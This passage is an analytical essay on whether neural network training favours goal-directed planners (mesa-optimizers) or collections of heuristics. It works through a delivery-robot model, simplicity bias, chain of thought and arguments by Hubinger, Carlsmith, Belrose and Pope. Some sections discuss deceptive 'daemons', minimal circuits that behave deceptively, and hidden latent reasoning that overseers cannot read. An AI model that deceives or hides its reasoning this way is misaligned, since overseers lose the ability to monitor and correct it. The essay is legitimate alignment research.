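$$L = (1 - h - ab)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = -2(1 - h - ab), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -2b(1 - h - ab).$$

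If $h$ starts at 0 and $a$ and $b$ start at 0.01, the slope is about $-2$ for the rule and about $-0.02$ for the map, so the rule grows 100 times as fast at first. Once $h$ is close to 1, almost no error remains, so both slopes are close to zero and the map stops growing. If the planner had five parts, each useless without all the others and each starting at 0.01, each part would at first grow 100 million times more slowly than the rule.

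This calculation assumes that the rule can remove all the error and that the parts of a planner have no other use. Where the rule fails, the remaining error continues to strengthen the map. An estimate of the distance to the destination also helps the robot choose a turn without search, so training could develop it for that purpose and build search around it later. Hubinger and colleagues add that larger networks can implement more algorithms, which should make a mesa-optimizer easier to reach. They leave open how often training escapes from solutions that no small change improves.

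### The comparison with evolution

Humans are the standard example of a mesa-optimizer. Vendrov objects that evolution favored compact procedures because it had to fit the instructions for a brain into a genome, and that gradient descent has no such bottleneck. If the robot's builder could pass it only 100,000 bits, the 14,000-bit planner would fit but the two-million-bit table would not. Gradient descent can store the whole table if the network has room.

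Vendrov mentions that machine learning could acquire a similar bottleneck if training were spread over many computers with slow connections between them. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a bottleneck could also arise in a system that has to learn a single method for designing networks for many different problems.

A commenter on Vendrov's essay thinks he makes too much of the genome. The commenter argues that nobody could build a steam engine from a bundle of heuristics unless long trial and error had first produced heuristics for building steam engines. Vendrov finds it more plausible that humans owe their success to language and imitation, which let them accumulate knowledge across generations. The commenter accepts that culture matters but does not see how that makes search unimportant. The two explanations are compatible, since people can only accumulate inventions that somebody has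 made. The genome may explain why evolution produced planners, but the usefulness of planning might have been enough by itself.

### Minimal circuits

If a network has little time to run, it makes sense to do as much work as possible beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues note that developers of many machine learning models use vastly more computation to train a model than to run it, so it is generally better to do most of the optimization during training and produce "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". A penalty on running time would strengthen this tendency. They also offer a conjecture, which they call speculative, that the smallest or shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is an arrangement of simple logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output.

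The idea goes back to *Open question*, a 2018 post in which Paul Christiano asked whether minimal circuits are free of "daemons", programs with goals of their own that make good predictions because doing so serves those goals. A daemon has to work out whether it should predict well. If the answer is always yes, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just make the prediction, so the smallest circuit should contain no daemon. Christiano thought this would be hard to prove, because the parts of a circuit can be so entangled that no efficient method separates the useful computation from the rest. He also thought the question had little practical importance in itself, because nearly all realistic learning methods have a strong bias toward simplicity.

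Christiano's reasoning applies better to hidden motives than to search. A delivery robot that first decides whether to deliver the parcel could skip that step and perform just as well, but it would still have to find the route. The conjecture in the 2019 paper also covers search, so it needs the further claim that stored answers or direct rules always take less computation than working out an answer.

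Hubinger argued later in 2019 that minimal circuits could still be deceptive. He considers a set of tasks so varied that the fastest way to handle them all is to learn a policy for each task as it comes up and then run it. One such task might be to classify a picture using labeled examples supplied with it. He then combines the tasks into one that begins by drawing one of them at random. Average performance on the combined task is the same as average performance across the separate tasks, so the same circuit is minimal for both. If the learning process produces a deceptive policy on one of the separate tasks, the minimal circuit for the combined task therefore behaves deceptively in at least one situation.

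The result depends on its premise that learning is the fastest method. One critic asked why the circuit would not instead contain the finished policies and a quick test to choose among them. Hubinger answered that stored policies take more room as the number of tasks grows, while a learning procedure does not. Vendrov rejects the premise for modern tasks and networks. He adds that Hubinger considers the worst case, while his own concern is what usually happens. Gradient descent also does not look for minimal circuits. Hubinger's argument still shows that even a strong preference for fast computation could fail to eliminate search when tasks are varied enough.

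### Goals without search

Vendrov makes an exception for randomized mazes, and he also limits his conclusion to search. Gradient descent might still favor control, in which a system compares the present state with a desired one and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat, for example, represents a target temperature and corrects departures from it without considering alternatives. Vendrov says that gradient descent could produce control systems with several levels, and that these could represent outcomes and behave in a goal-directed way. He cites AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, as an example of what a system can do without examining many possibilities, and he considers it superhuman.

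One such controller is a robot that always takes the street that most reduces its distance to the parcel's address. Its single goal can be stated briefly, and it runs in a few steps, but it gets stuck at dead ends. Limited computation thus counts against long searches but not against having a single goal. A network could save steps by using many unrelated rules, or by using one goal and a quick way of moving toward it.

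### What chain of thought changes

Vendrov wrote before reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A transformer generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and takes each new token as input to the next forward pass. What the last layers compute in one pass can therefore reach the first layers in the next. A model that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a computation up to 1,000 times as long as a single pass allows, if it can write the intermediate results into the text.

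Theoretical work makes the gain precise. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. With enough chain of thought, they can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. More steps continue to help. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that

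$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}),$$

where $\mathrm{CoT}(r(n))$ is the set of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve with a number of steps proportional to $r(n)$ on inputs of length $n$. The result holds for any positive $\varepsilon$ and any reasonable $r(n)$ that is at least $n$. For example, some problems are solvable with about $n^{1.1}$ steps but not with about $n$. Very short chains add much less: according to *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026), chains no longer than about $\log n$ do not take transformers into a larger class of problems.

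For the robot, a chain of thought removes both of the planner's disadvantages. If the robot writes five tokens for each junction it examines, a search through 400 junctions takes 2,000 tokens. Because the model applies the same layers to every token, it needs only one copy of the search procedure, so the planner's short description is an advantage again. Hubinger and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that the ability to save intermediate results and return to them favors mesa-optimizers, because it reduces the implicit penalty on long computations.

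The extra steps also improve accuracy in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment that tested a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 20.6% with intermediate steps and 5.2% when the researchers trained the model to answer without them. But neither this experiment nor the proofs show that models use the steps to search. A chain of thought can also be a series of heuristics, each triggered by the text so far.

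Vendrov's argument still applies to each forward pass, which suggests that long searches will now take place more in the written chain, where people may be able to read them, than inside the network. That could change with the architecture. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses models that gain extra steps without putting their intermediate results into words. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that produces text by repeatedly revising a whole passage. Its longest hidden computation could be 28.6 times as long as that of the corresponding standard model if the intermediate versions are unreadable, but only 1.1 times as long if they are readable.

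### Penalties on length

Long chains of thought use a lot of compute, so a developer may want to reward a model for correct answers and penalize it for every token it writes. This penalty restores the pressure toward heuristics and makes it stronger than Vendrov described, because the model now earns more reward by finishing early. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of time penalty to favor heuristics prepared in advance.

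How far it goes depends on how well the heuristics work. Suppose a correct route earns a reward of 1 and each token costs $\lambda$. A search takes 2,000 tokens and always finds the route, while a set of rules takes 20 tokens and is right 90% of the time. The rules earn more when

$$0.9 - 20\lambda > 1 - 2{,}000\lambda,$$

which is true when $\lambda$ is greater than about 0.00005. In an irregular town where the rules are right only half the time, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 0.00025. With a penalty between these values, the best policy uses rules in the regular town and searches in the irregular one, if it can tell them apart cheaply. The penalty also rewards a shorter search, such as A*.

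## The case that heuristics can share knowledge without sharing a goal

Almost all of the planner's advantage in storage comes from its map and route-finding program. A network could have both and still be a bag of heuristics, if its rules used them to pursue different goals in different contexts.

Suppose the delivery robot is no longer given addresses and has to choose its own destinations. It has rules such as "when the battery is low, go to the charging station", "at eight in the morning, go to the bakery" and "when it snows, go to the depot". Whichever rule is active, the robot uses the same map and route-finding program to get there. The rules are still heuristics, because the robot never works out what going to the bakery would achieve. They have no common goal, but the map is a shared representation. If a street closes, marking the closure on the map once corrects the routes for every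 rule.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, a well-known theory of human values, has this structure. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the research group CHAI (Center for Human-Compatible AI), summarizes it. A shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. When a friend's smile triggers the brain's reward system, the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, become stronger and influence later decisions. *Broad Picture of Human Values* adds that most of the complexity of such a mind lies in its model of the world. The shards can be very simple if-then functions and still produce complex behavior, because they act on that model. The essay describes this account as compelling but not a complete explanation of how people work.

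### Ten rules or ten thousand

Each of the robot's rules takes about 30 bits, with 20 to specify the trigger from about a million possible conditions and 10 to specify the destination from 1,000 junctions. The rules can be this short because the robot already represents the junctions and the conditions. Spelling out a goal from scratch could take several times as many bits.

Ten rules add 300 bits to the 14,000 for the map and the program, which makes 14,300. Even an objective that took no bits could save only those 300, or about 2%. The compression argument is therefore very weak against ten rules that share a planner. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues cannot represent this case because it assumes that each situation needs a completely distinct policy.

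In practice an objective takes some bits too, and it may not reproduce every rule. The number of bits saved by replacing the rules with one objective is

$$(n - e)\,r - G,$$

where $n$ is the number of rules, $r$ is the length of each rule, $G$ is the length of the objective, and $e$ is the number of rules that the objective fails to reproduce and the robot has to keep as exceptions. Suppose that the objective takes 2,000 bits and there are no exceptions.

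| Rules | Total with separate rules | Total with one objective | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14,300 | 16,000 | none (1,700 bits longer) |
| 100 | 17,000 | 16,000 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 44,000 | 16,000 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 314,000 | 16,000 | 95% |

The objective becomes the shorter description at 67 rules. With 10,000 rules, the list alone takes 300,000 bits, far more than the map and the program, so a bias toward short descriptions would strongly favor one objective if a short one reproduces all the rules. Which description the bias favors therefore depends largely on how many contexts need their own rule and whether such an objective exists.

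### What one objective has to reproduce

Suppose the 10,000 rules send the robot to wait at different junctions depending on the hour, the day and the weather, and training rewards it for picking up parcels quickly. The objective "wait where the next parcel is most likely to appear" could replace the whole list, but the robot can act on it only if it can predict where parcels will appear. These predictions take few bits if demand follows a simple pattern, but 200,000 bits if demand is irregular and the robot has to store 20 bits about it for each of the 10,000 contexts. That brings the total to 216,000 bits and reduces the saving from 95% to 31%, and at 30 bits per context the saving disappears.

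Replacing rules with an objective therefore moves some of the information from the rules into the model of the world. This adds little complexity when the network needs that information anyway. For instance, a robot that already forecasts demand to schedule its charging can reuse the forecast to pursue the objective. A network that has a rich model of the world for other reasons is thus a better candidate for a single objective than one that would have to learn the relevant facts just to act on the objective.

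Sometimes no short objective reproduces all the rules. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 rules reflect the habits of particular shopkeepers, which have nothing to do with where parcels appear. If the robot already has the forecast, one objective with 1,000 exceptions takes 46,000 bits to describe. That is much shorter than the full list, so a bias toward short descriptions can favor a mix of the two, with one main goal and many local exceptions.

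The objective also takes longer to apply. A rule gives the destination immediately, but a robot with a single objective has to compare possible destinations before it can plan a route. With ten rules, using the objective instead reduces storage by at most 2%, which would have to outweigh the extra computation needed each time the robot chooses where to go.

### The cost of a goal in a large model

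A large language model represents far more than the streets of a town, so a goal should take up an even smaller part of it. Joe Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments* (2023) estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save.

Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a model uses to represent a concept. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them, or ten billion, for concepts as complex as "honesty", and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. He considers this number of concepts conservative, since a large dictionary contains about 500,000 words. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. A goal that took only one parameter would therefore save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model's capacity, compared with a goal that needed its own representation of honesty.

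The true saving is probably much smaller, because a capable model has to understand honesty whatever its goal is. The relevant measure is how many extra parameters it takes to turn an existing concept into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese aesthetic appreciation of imperfect, impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may well take more parameters to represent, but once a model has both concepts, it is not clear that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

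A goal of this kind only has to point to a concept elsewhere in the model. If there are $2^{50}$ concepts, a different string of 50 bits can identify each one, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, a goal with an average pointer uses at most 50 more parameters than a goal with the simplest pointer, which is one twenty-billionth of the model. Some pointers might be shorter than others. In a numbered list, for example, a concept at position 15 takes about 4 bits to identify and one at position 125,355 takes about 17. But that difference is only 13 bits, and Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why concepts that are simple to represent should also be simple to point to.

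Carlsmith compares different goals among models he assumes are goal-directed. In the toy analysis he discusses, which comes from Hubinger, the models have the same world model and optimization procedure and differ only in their goals. Using his figures to compare one goal with many heuristics is an inference, but a reasonable one when the heuristics share a world model and a planner, because the remaining difference is again in the goals and the conditions that activate them.

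If a rule has two 50-bit pointers, one to its trigger and one to its goal, ten rules take 1,000 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is about a billionth of a trillion-parameter model, and it would take 100 million such rules to fill 1% of the model. Rules in real networks may be much larger, since a rule might occupy whole neurons, but even at 10,000 parameters each, a million rules would fit in that 1%. A difference as small as 50 bits might still influence training, depending on how training weighs simplicity, but not because the model lacks space.

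Carlsmith also doubts that a bias toward simple beliefs would carry over to goals. Neural networks may have a simplicity bias because patterns in the world tend to be simple, so the bias helps them make predictions. Unless there are moral facts of a certain kind, there are no "true goals" that the bias could help a network find. Training would have to favor simple goals for a reason other than accuracy, much as someone might prefer a simple morality without believing that any morality is objectively correct.

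This argument is weaker when the reward follows a simple rule. If the robot's employer rewards fast pickups in every context, a robot that learns this pattern will choose well in new contexts, where ten separate rules may give it no guidance. The same preference for simplicity that helps a network predict the world could then lead it to one objective. If the reward reflects many unrelated demands, no such pattern exists.

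### Whether training would build a goal slot

In the estimates above, the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it. If the content of a "goal slot" changed from "bakery" to "depot", the rest of the network would stay the same and immediately begin to work toward the depot. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that training is unlikely to produce such a design, because it is generally better to train a whole network for a task than to assemble it from separately trained, reusable modules.

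Beren Millidge argues that fully separating a network's goals from its knowledge and methods is inefficient. A network that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is irrelevant to its present goal but could be relevant to another. It cannot specialize its methods to the problems it faces, and it must give up stored answers to recurring problems whenever they would make it less general. Millidge therefore sees no reason to treat full separation as the default or as an ideal.

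In the robot example, a table of turns for a single destination takes 2 bits for each of 1,000 positions, or 2,000 bits. If the robot only goes to six places, the six tables take 12,000 bits, less than the 14,000 for the map and the general planner, and they also give an answer in far fewer steps. The two designs are equally long at seven destinations, and the map and planner are shorter only with more than seven.

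This counts against both a single objective in a slot and ten rules that share a fully general planner, since that planner has to accept any destination as input. A looser kind of sharing would partly avoid this problem. Several rules could use the same internal signal for whether a street is open, while each chose turns in its own quick way. Computing the signal once for all the rules would still save storage, and the network would have no slot in which one goal could replace another.

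Belrose and Pope also question what it means for a network to have a goal. They call the idea that goals are real internal causes of behavior "goal realism". They prefer "goal reductionism", the view that talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns of behavior. On this view, a trained system has many context-dependent heuristics, and people may or may not find it useful to summarize their effect as a goal.

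Researchers who try to detect goals disagree along similar lines. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), some attribute mental states such as intentions to a system whenever this helps explain and predict its behavior, while others treat goals as distinct internal states that they could measure by examining the network. Suppose the robot's ten rules always send it where a robot whose only objective is fast pickups would go. The first group would say the ten-rule robot has that goal, and the second would say it has only the ten rules. Because the two robots behave identically, asking whether simplicity favors a compact objective makes sense only on the second view.

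A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* uses the example of a chess program to defend explaining behavior by goals. Listing the program's moves in every circumstance would take a giant table, but "it's trying to win" gives similar predictions in far less space. However, making those predictions also requires a way to work out which moves are likely to win. A full description must include that method as well as the goal, and the method takes up most of the length. An observer's short description also does not establish that the program contains a separate representation of winning.

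### An explicit objective may not govern behavior

Belrose and Pope also argue that even a network with an explicit inner objective might not behave as though it pursued that objective. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system's inner objective is simple, but the plan it picks depends heavily on what the language model proposes.

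Hubinger and colleagues measure selection in bits, which makes the point more exact. Choosing the best of 16 proposals supplies 4 bits. If only one plan in a billion is any good, finding it takes about 30 bits, so the language model has to supply the other 26. Describing this system's behavior only by its objective therefore leaves out most of what determines the plan.

More proposals would give the objective more influence, but Belrose and Pope expect the resulting plans to exploit the classifier's mistakes rather than pursue fewer lawsuits in clever ways. For example, a plan might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never to operate. This example depends on the objective being a narrow classifier. A planner that predicts each plan's consequences and compares them with a concept in a detailed world model might pursue its objective more faithfully. Belrose and Pope concede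 that a real inner optimizer would probably differ from their example, but they think it would still use scores from an internal classifier to select among computations.

Carlsmith replied in the comments that explicitly represented goals help explain what people do. Someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there and can see how the ticket will get them there. He thinks goal reductionism risks leaving this out. A model that reasons strategically about explicit goals, as people do, would have goals in a fairly strong sense.

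Another commenter grants that it is unclear whether people have anything like a goal slot, but argues that some changes to a person's brain would make them coherently pursue different goals. Anyone who argues that AI systems will have no internal goals therefore has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to people. This is a good reply to the claim that goals are only patterns in behavior. It does less to support a single objective, since a person can have an explicit goal of reaching New York today and an unrelated one tomorrow.

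### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Carlsmith allows that a system's goals may be hard to separate from the rest of its cognition. *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* distinguishes two ways in which a system can pursue goals. In clean goal-directedness, its cognition divides neatly into a goal and an engine that pursues it. In messy goal-directedness, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that become active in particular situations, so it is hard to tell final goals from intermediate goals, abilities and beliefs. Carlsmith says that the distinction is a matter of degree and that he is not fully clear about it himself.

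Carlsmith places people somewhere in the middle, since a human mind seems to combine a general planner with many local heuristics. People can usually work out how to do a task they have never done before, so they must have some reusable capacity for planning. Yet much of what they do is not explicitly planned. Someone may not want a cookie until they pass the jar, then take one without having decided to. People also follow maxims such as "honesty is the best policy" without calculating each time whether honesty serves their aims.

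Carlsmith expects varied environments to favor explicit planning, and a need for speed in a limited range of environments to favor local heuristics. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, but the same rules might fail badly with cryptocurrency. Even very advanced AI systems have bounded resources and limited experience, so he thinks they will plausibly keep some local heuristics.

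Messiness makes the parameter estimates less reliable, because a 50-bit pointer is enough to specify a goal only if the network can redirect its abilities by changing the pointer. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable people applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a compassionate animal-rights advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal welfare, while Fred is indifferent to animals and loves the work for its own sake. Fred will probably do the job better, because horror and pity will distract Bob and make him handle the animals less roughly. Bob's compassion is part of how he notices and responds to things, so a small change in what he wants would not give him Fred's motives and the performance that goes with them.

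If a network's goals are mixed with its abilities in this way, merging ten goals could require changes to many heuristics and patterns of attention. The merger might shorten the network by more than the pointer estimates suggest, because some heuristics would become unnecessary. But many parameters would have to change together, and some intermediate networks might perform worse than the original. The pointer estimates are therefore a poor guide to how much merging goals would shorten a messy network and how difficult the merger would be.

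### Counting goals and measuring their length

A different reply to Belrose and Pope defends simplicity arguments by tying them to the number of possible solutions. Belrose and Pope criticize arguments that count the solutions of each kind to predict what training will probably produce, pointing out that a similar count wrongly predicts that networks will only memorize. In one experiment, a network learned from 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with four-digit numbers. Almost every function that fits those 992 problems gets most of the others wrong, yet such networks do learn to solve new problems.

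A commenter on the essay replies that "the counting argument and the simplicity argument are two sides of the same coin". The commenter argues that we should count the ways to implement a function in a program or network, rather than the functions themselves. A shorter specification then has more implementations, as in Wentworth's argument about free parameters, so networks that generalize using a short program can vastly outnumber networks that memorize.

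The equivalence also affects the comparison between one goal and many. The robot's ten rules take 300 bits if every bit has to be exactly right. Suppose training leaves 5 bits of each trigger undetermined, because the conditions they would distinguish never occur. Then $2^{50}$ different lists of ten rules perform equally well in training, and training has to fix only 250 bits to reach one of them. A single objective may leave some bits undetermined too. We should therefore compare how many bits training has to fix for each, which can be fewer than the full descriptions contain.

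One participant in the same discussion asked what counting adds if simplicity already determines how likely each solution is. The reply was that counting still works if each solution is weighted correctly. That is correct, but it doesn't explain where the weights come from. Belrose and Pope observe that if "simple" means "short in a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses", then simplicity is just another word for likelihood. Carlsmith similarly warns against "trivial simplicity", which equates a simple hypothesis with a probable one. To predict that training will favor one goal, an argument needs a measure of simplicity that is defined independently of what training is likely to produce, and evidence that training favors solutions that are simple by that measure.

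*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to explain why the choice of measure matters so much. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if one chooses the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one chooses a random point on a radius and draws the chord through that point at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one chooses the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to pick the chord. Similarly, choosing to describe a mind as a set of goals plus a world model can distort how common different kinds of mind appear to be.

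A commenter on the essay objected that some ways of describing the possibilities are more principled than others, even if none is uniquely correct. The author partly agreed, saying that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train these systems.

In a language that describes the robot's policies as a map, a planner and a list of goals, a policy with one goal has a shorter description than a policy with ten. The two are equally long in a language that can only list a turn for every position and context. A trained network consists of parameters that gradient descent has adjusted in small steps, not a description in either language, so the lengths that matter are those that this process is sensitive to.

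## Which kind of simplicity gradient descent favors

To find out what gradient descent is sensitive to, researchers can first set a network's parameters at random, without training it. If some functions appear far more often than others, the cause must lie in how the network turns parameters into outputs. Researchers can then check whether gradient descent favors the same functions.

### Networks with random parameters

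Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network small enough for them to count its functions. It takes seven binary inputs, passes them through two layers of 40 neurons and outputs a single 0 or 1. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible input combinations, so each function can be written as a column of 128 outputs. The network can produce almost all of the $2^{128}$ possible columns, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The researchers drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

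If all functions had equal shares of parameter space, the group would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, some appeared again and again. Their frequencies closely fit a curve on which the $r$-th most common function has the share

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

The most common function takes up about 1.1% of all parameter settings. If the curve continues to the rarest functions, the shares span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because only about ten orders of magnitude can be measured directly with ten billion draws.

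The common functions are also simple. The group measured this by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is based on how well a standard compression method shortens the column of outputs. A column of zeros compresses very well, and one without a pattern hardly at all. A result from algorithmic information theory limits how common a complex function can be:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that random parameters produce the function $f$, and $\tilde{K}(f)$ is its approximate description length. The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. If $a = 1$, ten extra bits of complexity lower the limit by a factor of 1,024. Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar patterns with other measures of complexity, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function. They also found a similar pattern in a four-layer image network that they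 ran on 1,000 photographs.

The formula gives an upper limit, so it rules out large shares for complex functions but does not guarantee a large share to every simple function. Functions found by random draws tend to be close to the limit, but these draws mostly find functions with large shares. A function with a short description could be far below the limit and never turn up.

$P(f)$ also includes every parameter setting that produces $f$, whatever algorithm the network uses, so experiments of this kind cannot show whether a network contains the delivery robot's table or its planner when both give the same turns.

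### From random parameters to trained networks

Choosing parameters at random until they fit the data predicts the results of gradient descent surprisingly well. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated how likely SGD is to arrive at a given function that fits the training data, and how likely random parameters that fit the data are to produce the same function. The two probabilities correlated closely across a range of architectures and datasets. Training thus seems to find functions roughly in proportion to the volume of parameter space that produces them. The smaller differences that remained depended on how the researchers tuned the training.

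Some property of the architecture other than its simplicity bias could still be the reason networks generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, therefore looked for a network whose simplicity bias they could weaken. They used neurons that apply the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. In such networks, widening the spread of the random weights makes complex functions more common.

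The group trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better on the test inputs than a coin toss. Networks with a strong simplicity bias generalized well when the target function was simple. Networks with weights spread eight times as widely fitted the training data too, but made many more mistakes on simple targets. Both did badly when the target was very complex. (The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, without the question mark.)

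Even the weaker bias gave the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the average share, but it failed because complex functions are so numerous. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. In the strongly biased network, each extra bit also roughly halves the share of an individual function, so every level of complexity has about the same total share.

The training data then determines which level dominates. Suppose the target takes 20 bits to describe and occupies $2^{-20}$ of parameter space. A patternless function matches 64 given outputs with probability $2^{-64}$. Even if patternless functions occupied all of parameter space, only $2^{-64}$ of it would fit the data. The target would still occupy $2^{44}$, or about 18 trillion, times as much space as all the patternless functions that fit.

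*Solomonoff induction* cautions against treating such results as evidence of a universal preference for simplicity. Every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, so the practical question is which kinds of data suit those of neural networks. The networks in these experiments learned fixed correct answers until they made no training errors, whereas the policies in dispute are reinforcement learning agents, whose training data keeps changing as their behavior changes. Training may match random sampling less closely for them.

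### The volume around a solution

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, applies the idea of volume to the neighborhood of a single solution. Take a parameter setting with the lowest loss in its neighborhood, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is higher by less than $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

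where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. A small $\lambda$ means that much of the neighborhood works almost as well as the solution itself.

Consider a network with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is $a^2 + b^2$, both parameters have to be close to zero. The settings with a loss below $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ form a disc with an area of about 0.0003. If the loss is $a^2$, then $b$ can take any value, and the good settings form a strip with an area of 0.04, about 127 times as much. Making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the strip by only 10. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is therefore 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. In ordinary cases like these, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters that affect the loss, so $2\lambda$ works as an effective parameter count. This count can be fractional. A loss of $a^4$,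 which is flatter near zero, gives $\lambda = ¼$ and so a count of ½.

A Bayesian learner that has seen $n$ examples gives the region around a solution a weight of roughly

$$e^{-(nL + \lambda \ln n)},$$

where $L$ is the average loss per example. At equal loss, the region with the lower learning coefficient wins. With a million examples, a difference of 2 in $\lambda$ makes one region $10^{12}$ times as likely as the other. But the preference gives way easily to better performance, because the region with the higher coefficient catches up if its loss is lower by just 0.00003 per example.

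$\lambda$ is a property of a neighborhood in parameter space, not of a function, so it can differ between a planner and a table that always choose the same turns. This makes singular learning theory a better basis for the compression argument than counts of functions. However, the formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and gradient descent may stop in a region with a higher coefficient because it never finds a path to a better region.

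A low learning coefficient is also not the same as a short program. If the robot's planner runs through a transformer's layers, training has to fix the parameters of all 63 copies of its search procedure. A low coefficient therefore probably reflects a mixture of short description and fast computation, which brings the theory somewhat closer to Vendrov's view that limited computation favors heuristics.

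### Weight norm and distillation

In the comments on Wentworth's essay, Vendrov attributed generalization to a small weight norm, which training can encourage through weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. He also objected to the volume argument. If a good policy left most parameters free, he argued, it should be possible to distill a model like GPT-3 by training a network with 10 to 100 times fewer parameters to imitate it. He said that in practice performance fell dramatically when the smaller network was less than about half the size of the original, and concluded that most of the parameters were essential.

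Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, asked why anyone should expect a factor of ten. If half of all directions in parameter space are flat, meaning movement along them does not change the loss, the solution already occupies a very large volume. For example, if 500 of 1,000 binary parameters are free, $2^{500}$ settings implement the same policy, yet removing the free parameters only halves the network's size.

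Bushnaq also doubted that free directions always line up with individual parameters. Suppose an output depends only on the sum of two weights, each equal to 0.5. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing, so this is a free direction. But deleting either weight halves the sum unless the other doubles, so both look essential even though one would be enough. Distillation trains a new network, so it could in principle find the one-weight version, but only if training can reach it. Poor distillation results are therefore weak evidence against the volume argument.

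Bushnaq suspected that a small weight norm and a short description might be roughly equivalent. He reported that the low-loss region around a solution is wider when the network computes fewer and smaller independent features. A penalty on weights also penalizes passing information between parts of the network, so it should reduce the number of independent features too. He was not sure that this is exactly the same as description length. Vendrov answered that it would definitely be a crux for him if weight norm and description length exerted roughly the same selection pressure.

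More recent theory tends to support Bushnaq's view. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) concludes that ordinary norm minimization is a very strong preference for algorithmic simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity is another name for description length. The paper cites a 2025 proof by Jacot that weight norm is equivalent to the size of a binary circuit. But the two results may have different implications for whether training favors a planner. In a circuit without loops, every step of a computation needs its own gates, so a preference for small circuits penalizes a short program that runs for a long time. Whether a small norm favors search then depends on whether the network can reuse its weights from step to step.

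### Where the bias comes from

If the bias comes from the way parameters map to functions, changing the network's components should change the bias. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this in *Neural Redshift* (2024) by setting the parameters of many kinds of network at random and evaluating each network on a regular grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of each network's output by how quickly it oscillates across the grid, by the degree of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and by how well it compresses. The three measures agreed closely.

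The most important component was the activation function, the non-linear step that each neuron applies to its input. The common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose sharply as depth and weight size increased. Residual connections, which let information skip a layer, and layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values, made the functions simpler. Multiplying internal signals together, as transformers do in their attention layers, increased complexity. The number of neurons per layer made no difference.

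Transformers showed the same pattern. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, tended to generate repetitive, easily compressible text, and swapping its activation functions changed how complex the text was. The usual components of a transformer therefore produce a simplicity bias on balance, though not all neural networks have one.

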